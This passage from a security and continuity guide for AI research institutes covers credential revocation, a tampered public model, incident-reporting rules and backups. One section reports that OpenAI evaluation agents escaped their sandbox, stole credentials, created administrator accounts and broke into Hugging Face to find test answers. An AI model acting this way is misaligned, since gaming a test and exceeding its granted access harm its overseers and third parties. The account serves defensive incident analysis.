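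Suppose an intruder takes over a notebook server that holds two researchers' model tokens, a cloud storage key and an SSH key for the cluster. The institute replaces all four. The SSH key opens a cluster account whose files contain five more credentials. The institute treats those as stolen too, unless cluster logs stored where the intruder couldn't edit them show that nobody used the SSH key during the intrusion. The team repeats this check for each machine the stolen credentials can open, until it finds no more exposed credentials.

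When there are many credentials to revoke, the team should start with those that can create others, such as administrator accounts and signing keys. Otherwise, the intruder can use them to replace any ordinary tokens the team revokes.

### A public model altered for 19 hours

Suppose an intruder finds a token that can change the institute's most popular public model, which consists of 34 files. Nobody has yet set up an alarm for changes to release repositories, but a program compares the public files with a signed list of hashes every morning.

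| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 14:10 | The intruder changes the model |
| Sunday 08:50 | The daily comparison fails and alerts the on-call responder |
| 09:04 | She revokes the token and tries to use it from another machine, and the platform refuses |
| 09:10 | She takes the repository offline, 19 hours after the change |
| 09:40 | She has saved the altered files and the logs |
| 11:30 | The restored model is public again |
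| 12:00 | The institute sends its first warning |

**Comparing hashes.** The responder uses `sha256sum --check` to compare the saved copy with the signed list of hashes. Thirty-two files match, but one weights file and `config.json` do not. The command checks only files on the list, so she also counts the files in the repository and finds 35, one more than the list. The extra file is a Python program, and a new entry in `config.json` makes the loading software use it. Users who allow code from model repositories to run may therefore have run the intruder's program. Nobody can quickly tell what the changed weights do, so the team treats them as unsafe.

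The team restores the model by uploading the original files from its internal repository after checking their signature. The platform's history also contains the earlier version, but an intruder with write access may have altered that history too. The team removes the compromised version from the public history, because anyone who requests that exact version would otherwise still get it. Before making the model public again, the team checks the other repositories the token could access and looks for new members, keys and automated jobs. A colleague then downloads the restored model at home without logging in, and checks all 34 hashes and the number of files.

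**Finding who downloaded the model.** The model normally has 2,400 downloads a day, which suggests about 1,900 in 19 hours. Many of these are automated or repeated, so probably far fewer users are affected. The repository is gated with automatic approval, so the institute has a list of people with access, but not of those who downloaded the model that weekend. The institute therefore writes to everyone on the list. It also searches the platform for models based on its own that appeared after Saturday afternoon, and contacts their publishers.

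The warning email to users gives the repository's name, the exact version, the start and end times, and the hashes of the good and bad files. It tells users to delete the bad version from their computers, since restoring the repository doesn't change copies already there. Anyone who ran the Python program should disconnect that computer and replace every credential on it. The email also says when the next update will come. The institute posts the same text on its own website so readers can check that the email is genuine.

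The refusal at 09:04 shows that the token no longer works when used directly. After the warning goes out, the team checks the token again by using it to request a change to a test repository, and restarts the job that normally used it. The platform should refuse the request, and the job should run only with the replacement token.

The altered model was public for 1,140 minutes, and nobody knew for the first 1,120. An instant response on Sunday would have shortened the exposure by only 20 minutes. An alarm on every change, followed by the same 20-minute response, would have reduced the expected downloads from about 1,900 to 33.

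### After a theft of weights

The institute could revoke the token because the platform checks it at every request. Model weights run without any such check, so a thief who copies the file can run the model offline for years, and the institute cannot delete the copies or count them.

After a model is stolen, the organisation can still make the theft less useful. It should secure whatever the thief has not yet taken, such as the matching code, the adapters and the next checkpoint. If the stolen model also runs in a public service, the thief can study the copy offline to find prompts that defeat its safety training, then use them against the service. The operator may need stronger filters outside the model, or a different model.

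Courts and hosting platforms can limit open distribution of a stolen model. A platform can block files with the same hash as the stolen ones, but any change to a file defeats this, so it works mainly against careless reposting. A watermark may help identify altered copies. Police and courts can act against a known thief, although a thief in another country may be out of their reach.

The people at risk need to know as well. If the stolen model was trained on patient records and might reproduce them, the institute should treat the theft as a possible exposure of those records and call the hospital the same day. A frontier developer that loses a model with dangerous biological or cyber abilities should tell the government immediately, so that others can prepare.

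### Who must receive a report, and when

The rules below were current in early December 2026. Deadlines in hours include nights and weekends.

| Rule | Trigger | First deadline | Recipient | Frontier developers only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Act: without undue delay. Code: 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Yes |
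| GDPR | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high | No |
| NIS2 | Significant incident at a covered organisation | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | National incident response team or authority | No |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Yes |
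| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes |
| NIH controlled-access data | Data breach | 24 hours after identifying it | NIH | No |
| Other funders and data suppliers | Whatever the contract covers | Whatever the contract requires | The contact named in the contract | No |

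Under the EU AI Act's voluntary code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the five-day reporting period starts once a company reasonably suspects an incident. Unauthorised access to weights in secure storage counts as exfiltration even if nobody copies them. After the initial report, the company sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, the initial report is due within two days.

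The Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, normally with a 15-day limit, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains. This could one day matter to an institute that supplies a medical system, but the rules for many high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to organisations of any size. An institute that handles records on a hospital's behalf reports a breach to the hospital without undue delay, and the hospital reports it to the data protection authority. The first report may be incomplete.

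The reporting deadline remains 72 hours until a new law takes effect. EU governments want to extend it to 96 hours and require reports only when the risk to people is high, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported in October that talks with the European Parliament on the proposal would start once Parliament had agreed its own position.

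**NIS2**, an EU directive on cybersecurity, requires reports in stages, with the final one normally due a month after the 72-hour notice. The proposed reforms would change where organisations send these reports but not the deadlines, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. NIS2 can cover research organisations with at least 50 staff that do applied research for commercial use, and countries may add universities. A 60-person institute in the EU should ask a lawyer now whether it is covered.

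Both state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text of SB 53 on CounselStack requires every frontier developer to report incidents, not only those with revenue above $500 million. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the relevant incidents as harms that result from unauthorised access to weights, so a company may not have to report the theft of a model that has not yet caused harm.

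New York's shorter deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That leaves some room for delay during the investigation. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Companies should keep checking both state laws, because a December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge state AI rules they consider too burdensome (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

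In the 19-hour case, the institute may have no legal duty to report, because it isn't a frontier developer and the public model contained no patient data. NIS2 could still require a report if it covers the institute and the altered model caused others considerable damage. Warning users matters more than any of these reports, and the institute will have to do that itself because no regulator will.

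Organisations sometimes delay reporting an incident because they fear the report will look like a confession. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, says that the European Commission does not treat a report under the Act as an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will always hold in practice. A lawyer should prepare short report templates in advance, with spaces for the start time, the systems involved, the people affected, the actions so far and what is still unknown.

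### A two-hour exercise

The institute can practise all this with eight people, a facilitator, a test repository and a test token. Only the facilitator knows the story.

- **0 to 20 minutes.** The facilitator triggers an alarm about a change to the test repository. The on-call responder must reach the incident lead using only the paper list. The facilitator then announces that the lead is on a plane.
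- **20 to 45 minutes.** The responder revokes the test token, takes the repository offline and saves the evidence. She does this for real, while someone else records the times.
- **45 to 70 minutes.** The token turns out to have come from a notebook server. The team lists every credential that an intruder could have reached from there.
- **70 to 95 minutes.** The hospital calls to ask whether its records are safe, and a journalist calls five minutes later. The team writes the first warning and decides which deadlines have started.
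- **95 to 110 minutes.** Someone restores the repository from the signed copy and checks it from outside.
- **110 to 120 minutes.** The group writes down what failed, with a name and a date beside each repair.

Holding the exercise once a year is enough for most institutes, with another after a change of staff or platform. The facilitator should use a different playbook each time. The institute can then compare its times with targets of its own choosing, such as these:

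| Measure | From | To | 19-hour case | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The intruder's change | The responder gets the alarm | 18 hours 40 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time to revoke | The alarm | The service refuses the credential | 14 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time to stop downloads | The alarm | The repository is offline | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time to notify | The alarm | Users get the first warning | 3 hours 10 minutes | 4 hours |

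A planned exercise can't measure how long staff take to detect a compromise, because they are already expecting one. To measure this, the director can authorise a tester to make a harmless change to a real release repository, such as adding a blank line to its description, at a time nobody else knows. If no one has reported the change by the next morning, the institute should fix its alerts before it practises any other part of its response.

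## The July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was evaluating escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat. The models were looking for the answers to the test, ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill.

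Both companies published far more about the intrusion than organisations usually do. Hugging Face released a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August. Together they give a rare public account of how ordinary access rules, alarms and response plans performed against a fast and persistent attacker.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* peak at 7,677 on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). The agents still ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrative access on several clusters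 in less than 13 hours.

### Credentials that gave too much access

OpenAI's test machines had no direct internet access, so they got software packages from an internal service. By design, many research workloads logged in to that service with the same credential. On 26 June, agents used this credential to gain administrator rights over the service. If each workload had had its own credential, as least privilege requires, OpenAI could at least have traced the activity to one run and cut off only that run.

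On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset on the company's platform. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform and shared the tokens with other agents. About 19 hours later, the agents obtained their first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems. Mistakenly exposing credentials this way was not unusual. Ayrey's scan of the platform's public datasets found more than 200,000 working credentials.

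Hugging Face uses automated workers to convert datasets that strangers upload. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis of Hugging Face's timeline, reports that a worker's settings included cloud keys and a database password. Anyone who could read the worker's files could read these too. The password had no expiry date, and the agents used it to open an internal database six minutes after taking over the underlying machine. A worker that opens strangers' files needs to be isolated and hold no credentials, like an isolated machine used for checking downloads.

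That evening the agents read one stored object containing 136 keys. One key let them add devices to the company's private network, which they did 181 times. A single-use key would have prevented 180 of these additions. Tailscale, which makes the network software, acknowledges that temporary workload identities, traffic logs and safer default settings could have reduced the risk.

Another of the 136 keys belonged to a broker, a service that connects staff and programs to many of Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face had given the broker one credential for all the clusters it served, with full administrator rights on each. With that credential, the agents became administrators of two clusters within a second and went on to reach most of the others. Hugging Face admitted that it "had wrongly provisioned that broker".

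Delinea divides the agents' progress into 12 steps. In ten, the agents read something, usually a credential, and in the other two they used what they had read to create new tokens. Delinea sells identity security, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise credentials. The agents also needed previously unknown software flaws to reach the first secrets. But OpenAI also reports that credentials stored on the compromised machines took the agents much further than the flaws alone would have.

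### What Hugging Face did not find altered

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or applications, and it found its container images and published software packages clean. According to Delinea, the records of the internal database showed no changes by the compromised machines and no bulk copying. The agents proposed a change to a private code repository, but nobody merged it. The agents sent every destructive request to the cloud services as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out.

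Shivam writes in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents reached was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. OpenAI's later report describes private files from CyberGym, a related test, but does not make clear whether they were in the same five datasets. It also describes agents copying private data into public datasets, which briefly exposed some of this material to other people.

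The agents could create privileged containers in two connected clusters and held a credential that let them edit private code, so the lack of tampering doesn't mean that Hugging Face's controls prevented it. An attacker who wanted to poison models might have used the same access to try. Users who had recorded the hashes of their downloads could at least check those files themselves.

The accounts disagree on several details:

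- **The first commands on a worker.** OpenAI dates these to 16:07 UTC on 11 July. Delinea has the agents reading a credential from inside a worker at 10:10 and gaining administrator access to clusters at 22:43, which is 12 hours and 33 minutes later.
- **Forged tokens.** The agents stole a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. According to Delinea, Hugging Face saw the forged tokens used only on the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI reports that an agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account.
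- **The source of the answers.** OpenAI (2026) first wrote that the models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face later placed them in the five datasets.
- **The length of the intrusion.** Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that agents were inside for about three days before detection, and that Hugging Face had to rebuild a third of its infrastructure. However, only about 58 hours passed between the first leaked secret and the last recorded action. Hugging Face's own disclosure mentions rebuilding the compromised machines but gives no share.

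These differences do not change the main sequence of events. The disagreement over forged tokens matters most because it bears on whether a user's private file was among the losses.

### The two responses by date

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and some unauthorised internet access | |
| 27 June | An alert reports scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | |
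| 4–5 July | The package service fails under the agents' traffic. Responders find signs of administrator access, take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials | |
| 7 July | Tests of hacking skill resume | |
| 11 July | | Agents enter production systems |
| 13 July | | Staff cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the intrusion and recommends that users replace their tokens |
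| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data is affected | |
| 19 July | A new alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Responders start stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and ask the company to replace them | Staff have already replaced two of them, and the companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
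| 21 July | The company discloses its models' role | |
| From 23 July | Staff lock the weights, stop training the main model involved and begin rekeying its checkpoints | The technical timeline appears on 27 July |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact to 16 July, based on a talk by the company. OpenAI's written report gives 17 July and is probably more reliable, because the company had three more weeks to check it.

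OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem after the July outage, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It had removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt the service. Agents regained internet access less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

On 19 July, responders were still slower than the agents. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents had stolen more tokens and were reading 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets manager, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the runs almost three hours later. The next day, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

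Some of this access came from the package service's signing key, which agents had stolen on 13 July. They had left copies in storage that anyone on the network could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found the copies and used them to create new administrator tokens. The key was still valid because OpenAI hadn't yet discovered the theft.

### Why nobody joined the signals up

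By 5 July, two groups at OpenAI knew important parts of the problem. The team that noticed the agents' messages in late May also knew about the internet access. The responders on 27 June had found that agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other systems. But the people leading the July response did not understand how significant the agents' communication was. They dealt with a compromised package service, when the larger problem was that agents in separate test runs were working together and getting out.

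The nature of the test probably made this harder, because people running a hacking test expect scans and attempted break-ins, and may assume an alert is harmless once they trace it to the test. After identifying the run that caused an alert, responders should also check which machines it reached and which credentials it used, because it may have gone beyond its intended limits.

OpenAI's two August publications differ slightly on how clear the warnings were. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it uses "should" instead of "could". The stronger word seems fair for the period after 5 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had taken over an internal service, but less clearly fair for late May.

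Hugging Face's AI-based security tools combined several ambiguous warnings into what the company called "a coherent attack signal", according to Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test*. But the system didn't raise the alert's priority, so it never notified the on-call responder. The agents had entered production on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut them off on the Monday. All three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also fell on weekends.

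The two companies also didn't connect their investigations when they first spoke. On 17 July OpenAI asked whether it was a victim, and apparently didn't consider that it might be the source. Hugging Face's investigation also found the hostname of OpenAI's package service, but it is unclear when. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* cites a Reuters report that the agent wasn't identified as the attacker for about a week. OpenAI told Reuters that the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's own dates support the one-week figure, since seven days passed between the end of the attack and the match.

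The match came from routine work, as Hugging Face had replaced stolen credentials without knowing who took them and OpenAI was trying to get the ones it had found revoked. Companies investigating separate intrusions could compare such evidence in their first call. They can exchange hostnames, account names and times, and compare hashes of stolen credentials to find matches without revealing the credentials themselves. Sharing hashes is safe for long random tokens but not for ordinary passwords.

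A small institute can connect related alerts by keeping them all in one list, including those that turned out to be harmless. Before closing an alert, the responder searches the list for the same machine, service or credential. Three alerts about one package service in six weeks would then be hard to miss, even if a different person handled each.

### Investigating with a self-hosted model

Hugging Face used AI agents to review the 17,600 actions, reconstruct the timeline, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. Reading the actions at one a minute would take a person about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

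Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the real attack commands and other traces of the intrusion that investigators had to submit. Its disclosure didn't name the models, but its head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC that it had first tried Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Formosa Deportiva's *New details in the OpenAI Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, in-house.

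The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports complaints from some security researchers that the restrictions on leading models hinder defenders. The complaint has some merit here, because OpenAI had reduced its models' restrictions for the test, so the attacker had fewer limits than the investigators.

Providers cannot easily block attackers without also blocking victims, because a victim asking what a malicious script does may send the same text as an attacker who wants to improve it. An attacker can also claim to be investigating an incident, and if a provider accepted that claim from everyone, its filter would stop very little. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

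The best compromise so far is to verify defenders in advance and give them fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, only after the intrusion. An organisation that wants such access should apply before it needs it, because checking an applicant takes time and an intrusion may happen outside working hours.

Hugging Face recommends having a capable self-hosted model ready as well. An institute should run it on a machine outside the main cluster, since the intruder may have compromised the cluster. The model should get a read-only copy of the logs and no credentials or internet access, because the intruder may have planted instructions in the logs. A person should check every important finding against the original entries. The institute can test the arrangement by adding 20 known events to a month of old logs, then counting how many of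 them the model finds and how many other events it invents.

### The repairs, and which would have worked earliest

| Area | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July | Replaced the affected credentials, including the stolen signing key, and began replacing others as a precaution |
| Isolation | Removed the package service from the test environment, put risky code in virtual machines and added two independent layers of network controls | Closed the flaws in dataset processing, stopped programs on workers from obtaining the machine's cloud credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters |
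| Rebuilding | Started to rebuild the compromised cluster, its database and its storage | Rebuilt the compromised machines |
| Alarms | Is extending monitoring across research systems and building a tool to stop a whole type of evaluation at once | Made serious alerts call a responder within minutes |
| Decisions | Is setting clearer rules for who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart | Brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to the police |

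The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists three measures that worked: replacing credentials on a large scale, replacing machines instead of repairing them, and using AI to reconstruct the timeline. All three limit damage or help recovery after a break-in.

OpenAI also had to secure the models. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack and locked their weights. It stopped training and running the main model on 25 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down a little-used checkpoint from the same family. A full inventory took almost a week longer than the initial shutdown, even with the whole company involved. OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their old locations and began rekeying them. It has not said whether it is re-encrypting the weights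 or only rewrapping their data keys.

OpenAI's first chance to act on a formal alert was on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, when it could have stopped the run. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A pause helps only if the activity doesn't restart until someone understands the problem. OpenAI stopped and repaired the package service on 5 July, but the agents got out again after the tests resumed.

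Removing the package service would therefore most probably have broken the chain earliest. OpenAI rebuilt the service in July and removed it completely only after the 19 July alert. If it had removed the service on 5 July, the agents would have lost the route they used to reach the internet on 8 July. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, likewise identifies the basic fault as a shared component with network access that every agent could reach. Removing the shared credential was sensible but not enough, because the agents got out again after OpenAI had done it.

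At Hugging Face, revoking the 14 exposed tokens would probably only have delayed the attack, since the agents could have looked for others or tried to open a new account. Fixing the dataset flaws would have closed the agents' way in, but Hugging Face didn't know about them. A better test of a control is whether it still works when an attacker has found an unknown flaw. Delinea considers the most valuable change to be blocking workers from the machine's cloud credentials, because an attacker would then find it much harder to get from one worker to the rest of the cluster. This needed only a change of settings. Giving each cluster its own limited credential would have helped later in the attack, by containing an intruder who had already taken over one cluster.

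Any one of these repairs might not have been enough, because the agents tried thousands of actions and found new routes when old ones closed.

An institute's package mirror does much the same job as OpenAI's package service, and the safest design uses two machines. One downloads approved packages from the internet, and restricted jobs can't reach it. The other supplies those packages to jobs and can't open outside connections. Files move from the first machine to the second by hand or through a one-way transfer. To test this, someone with administrator rights on the second machine tries to contact an outside server the institute controls. The connection should fail, and the attempt should trigger a call to the on-call responder, even on a weekend.

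## Backing up, recovering and keeping research running

After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines and OpenAI stopped training one of its models. Research also stops for more ordinary reasons, such as a failed disk, a faulty script or a closed cloud account. Business continuity planning covers all of these. The institute ranks its services by the harm of losing them, sets limits on downtime and lost work, arranges backups and substitutes that meet those limits, and tests whether it can restore the services.

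The two limits are the recovery time objective (RTO), which is the longest acceptable outage, and the recovery point objective (RPO), which is the longest period of recent work one accepts losing. If a checkpoint store with an RTO of 24 hours and an RPO of two hours fails at noon, training must be able to resume by noon the next day from a checkpoint saved no earlier than 10 a.m. on the day of the failure. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) includes a template for the ranking and relates both limits to a third, the maximum tolerable downtime. The RTO should be shorter than this maximum because repairs often overrun.

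The 60-person institute might choose these values:

| Service | Harm if it fails | RTO | RPO | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity system | Nobody can log in, including the people doing the repairs | 4 hours | 1 hour | Emergency accounts |
| Key service | No job can open an encrypted model or dataset | 4 hours | Zero | Standby server at another site |
| Checkpoint store | Training stops | 24 hours | 2 hours after a crash, 24 hours if the whole store is lost | Disks in the training machines |
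| Labels written by volunteer doctors | Nobody can recreate them | 1 week | Zero | None |
| Public model page | Users can't download the model | 24 hours | The last release | Copy on a second host |

Staff should restore the identity system and the key service first because the other systems depend on them. A recovery point objective (RPO) of zero, meaning no data loss, requires saving a second copy of data before anyone relies on the first. The key service must therefore back up each new master key before encrypting anything with it, and the labelling website should confirm a label only after two stores have saved it. Restoring the identity system also reopens any account closed after the last backup, so staff have to close those accounts again.

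### Accidental losses at Kyoto and Purdue

In December 2021 a backup program deleted research files from Kyoto University's supercomputer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), the supplier, had updated a script meant to delete log files more than ten days old. The update overwrote the running script and left some of its variables undefined, according to Silicon Republic's *Software error causes 34m research files to be lost at Kyoto University*. HPE accepted "100% responsibility" in a letter that the university published, The Stack reports.

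Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) reports the loss of about 77 terabytes of data, or 34 million files, belonging to 14 research groups. The university could not restore four of the groups' files from backup. The deletions lasted 43 hours and averaged about 13,000 files a minute, so an alarm on mass deletion could have saved most of the data.

The backup was a mirror, so it deleted any file that had disappeared from the original. Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* says the new version keeps deleted files for about a week. Backups began to resume on 31 January 2022, more than six weeks after the loss, and the university advised users to make their own copies of important files. Neither notice estimates the cost of the lost work.

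Purdue University, in the United States, had a different failure in February 2026, when a group of disks in its main research file system failed beyond repair while the supplier was replacing a hard drive. Purdue University's *Data Depot Filesystem issue* (2026) reports that the university paused job scheduling on its clusters until 13 February. Snapshots, which record earlier states of a file system, didn't help because they depended on the same disks, and the disaster recovery copy was up to a month old. For recent files without another copy, the RPO was therefore a month, even if their owners had assumed it was shorter. Users who had also saved their files in the university's archive could restore them fastest.

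### Attacks on the British Library and Eindhoven

The Rhysida ransomware gang attacked the British Library, the UK's national library, in October 2023. The Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) reports that the attackers stole about 600 GB of files and encrypted or destroyed many of its servers. They probably used a stolen administrator's credentials on a remote-access server that didn't require a second login factor, but they destroyed too much evidence for the Library to be certain. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, is firmer in its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025), which blames the attack's escalation on the lack of multifactor authentication on an administrator account.

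The Library had safe copies of its digital collections but no working servers to restore them to. Some of its old software was no longer available or would not run on a secure modern system. The Library did not confirm which backups were usable until December. A searchable catalogue returned on 15 January 2024, 79 days after the attack. The Library had planned to renew its systems over 18 months, but readers there could not open its electronic legal deposit books and journals until April 2026, according to the British Library's *Electronic legal deposit material available* (2026). Its web archive was still unavailable then.

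Estimates of what the 2023 cyber attack cost the British Library differ because they count different things. The Library's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023/24* (2025) reports £0.6 million in directly attributable extra costs by March 2024. This excludes lost income, and the Library's commercial margin that year was £4.1 million below target, partly because of the attack. ITPro's *British Library issues £400,000 tender as rebuild continues after 2023 cyber attack* puts the recovery at £6 million to £7 million from reserves. In December 2025 the Library awarded a £2.4 million contract for a new digital preservation system, according to Find Tender's *Digital Preservation Repository*, though the Library would have had to replace some old systems anyway. None of these figures includes researchers' lost time. Readers consulted 240,000 items in the reading rooms in 2024/25, against a pre-attack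 target of 900,000, according to the British Library's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025).

Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands stopped a similar attack in January 2025. The intruder got in with leaked passwords through a remote-access system that did not require a second factor. After gaining administrator rights, they reset the password of a dormant emergency account and used it to explore the network. Shortly before 1 a.m. on a Sunday, they tried to disable a backup system. The university disconnected its whole network from the internet at 1:17, before the intruder encrypted anything.

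Eindhoven then stayed offline for a week while investigators examined more than 300 systems, 91 of which the intruder had touched. Fox-IT, the security company that helped, considers the week justified because reconnecting earlier could have let the attacker continue. Police later traced the attack to one of the world's largest cybercrime gangs, according to Cursor's *TU/e hacker turns out to be one of the world's largest* (2026). Fox-IT had judged the attacker's methods to be of average to low sophistication, but a well-resourced gang may not need better ones against a system that accepts a leaked password.

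### Backups that don't give thieves another copy

The usual backup rule is to keep three copies on two kinds of media, with one off site. For secret model weights, this seems to conflict with RAND's advice to keep few copies, since a thief needs only the least protected one. Encrypting the backups removes most of the conflict. If the off-site store holds only encrypted files and its administrators can't access the keys, someone who steals a backup from it doesn't get a usable model.

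The backups also need protection from the institute's own administrators, because an intruder may take over their accounts. The backup store should have separate administrators and logins. It should accept new files but not let anyone change or delete existing ones for a fixed period. The British Library's new design includes copies that cannot be altered and copies disconnected from the network.

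The alternative is to keep only the training data and code, and retrain if the weights are lost. Suppose the institute's next open model has a 1.6-terabyte checkpoint and takes 30 days to train on 64 GPUs. Computing costs $3 per GPU-hour, and storage costs $25 per terabyte a month. The institute keeps seven daily and four weekly backups, which total 17.6 terabytes.

| | Encrypted, unalterable backups | Retraining |
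|---|---|---|
| Cost | $440 a month | $138,240 for each full retraining |
| Recovery time | 3.6 hours to copy one checkpoint at 1 gigabit a second, plus checks | 30 days, plus any wait for machines |
| Result | The same model | A similar model that needs new tests |
| Effect on secrecy | Another encrypted copy to protect | No extra copy of the weights |
| Main weakness | Lost keys, or backups made after someone altered the weights | Missing data, code or software versions |

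A loss at a random point in the run would destroy, on average, half the work, worth $69,120. Ignoring staff time, the backups therefore pay for themselves if the chance of losing every other copy during the run is above about 0.6 percent. Most institutes should buy them. Retraining also depends on backups, because the data and code must be backed up too.

The institute could reasonably do without an off-site copy of the patient model, as long as the doctors have time to test a retrained replacement. The hospital keeps the original data, and retraining would cost $1,152 if fine-tuning takes eight GPUs two days. If the institute does want an off-site copy, sending it over the network would be far too slow under the project's daily cap on outgoing data. Two people can instead carry an encrypted disk to the second site, without adding an exception to the cap.

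Losing a model or having it stolen would do more harm to a frontier developer. The developer would have to pay for a very expensive training run again to replace a lost model, and a state could try to steal both the backup and its keys. The developer might keep two encrypted copies in separate buildings that both meet its highest security level, and none with an ordinary backup provider.

Unalterable backups can conflict with a promise to delete personal data. If the institute has promised patients that it will delete their data from backups within 90 days, it could lock those backups for 60 days. That leaves less time to discover that someone has altered the data, so the institute should keep backups without personal details for longer.

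### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving too often wastes computing time, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after a crash. If each save takes time *S*, failures occur every *M* on average, and the job saves at intervals of *T*, the share of time lost is roughly

*S*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, because a crash loses half an interval on average. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the formula that John Young published in 1974:

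*T* = √(2*SM*)

If each save takes five minutes and a failure occurs every three hours, the best interval between saves, *T*, is √(2 × 5 × 180), or about 42 minutes. The job then loses about 24 percent of its time, compared with 53 percent if it saves every ten minutes and 38 percent if it saves every two hours. Cutting the save time to one minute would reduce the best interval to 19 minutes and the loss to about 11 percent, so faster storage may be worth the money.

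A job on 800 machines would fail every three hours on average if each machine failed once every 100 days and any failure stopped the job. The institute's smaller run saves every two hours, which is the best interval when a save takes five minutes and the run fails once a day.

Young's formula assumes that failures occur at random and at a steady rate, but they often cluster after an update. It also assumes that training stops during a save, but some software copies the checkpoint in the background. It leaves out the time needed to restart and the effect of frequent saves on other users of shared storage. The approximation gets worse as the interval between saves approaches the time between failures.

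Above all, the formula assumes that the saved checkpoint survives and is sound. Frequent checkpoints on the main storage system protect against a crashed job, but not against an intruder or a deletion like the one at Kyoto. The institute therefore also needs to copy checkpoints elsewhere on a slower schedule, such as once a day.

### Outside platforms and clouds

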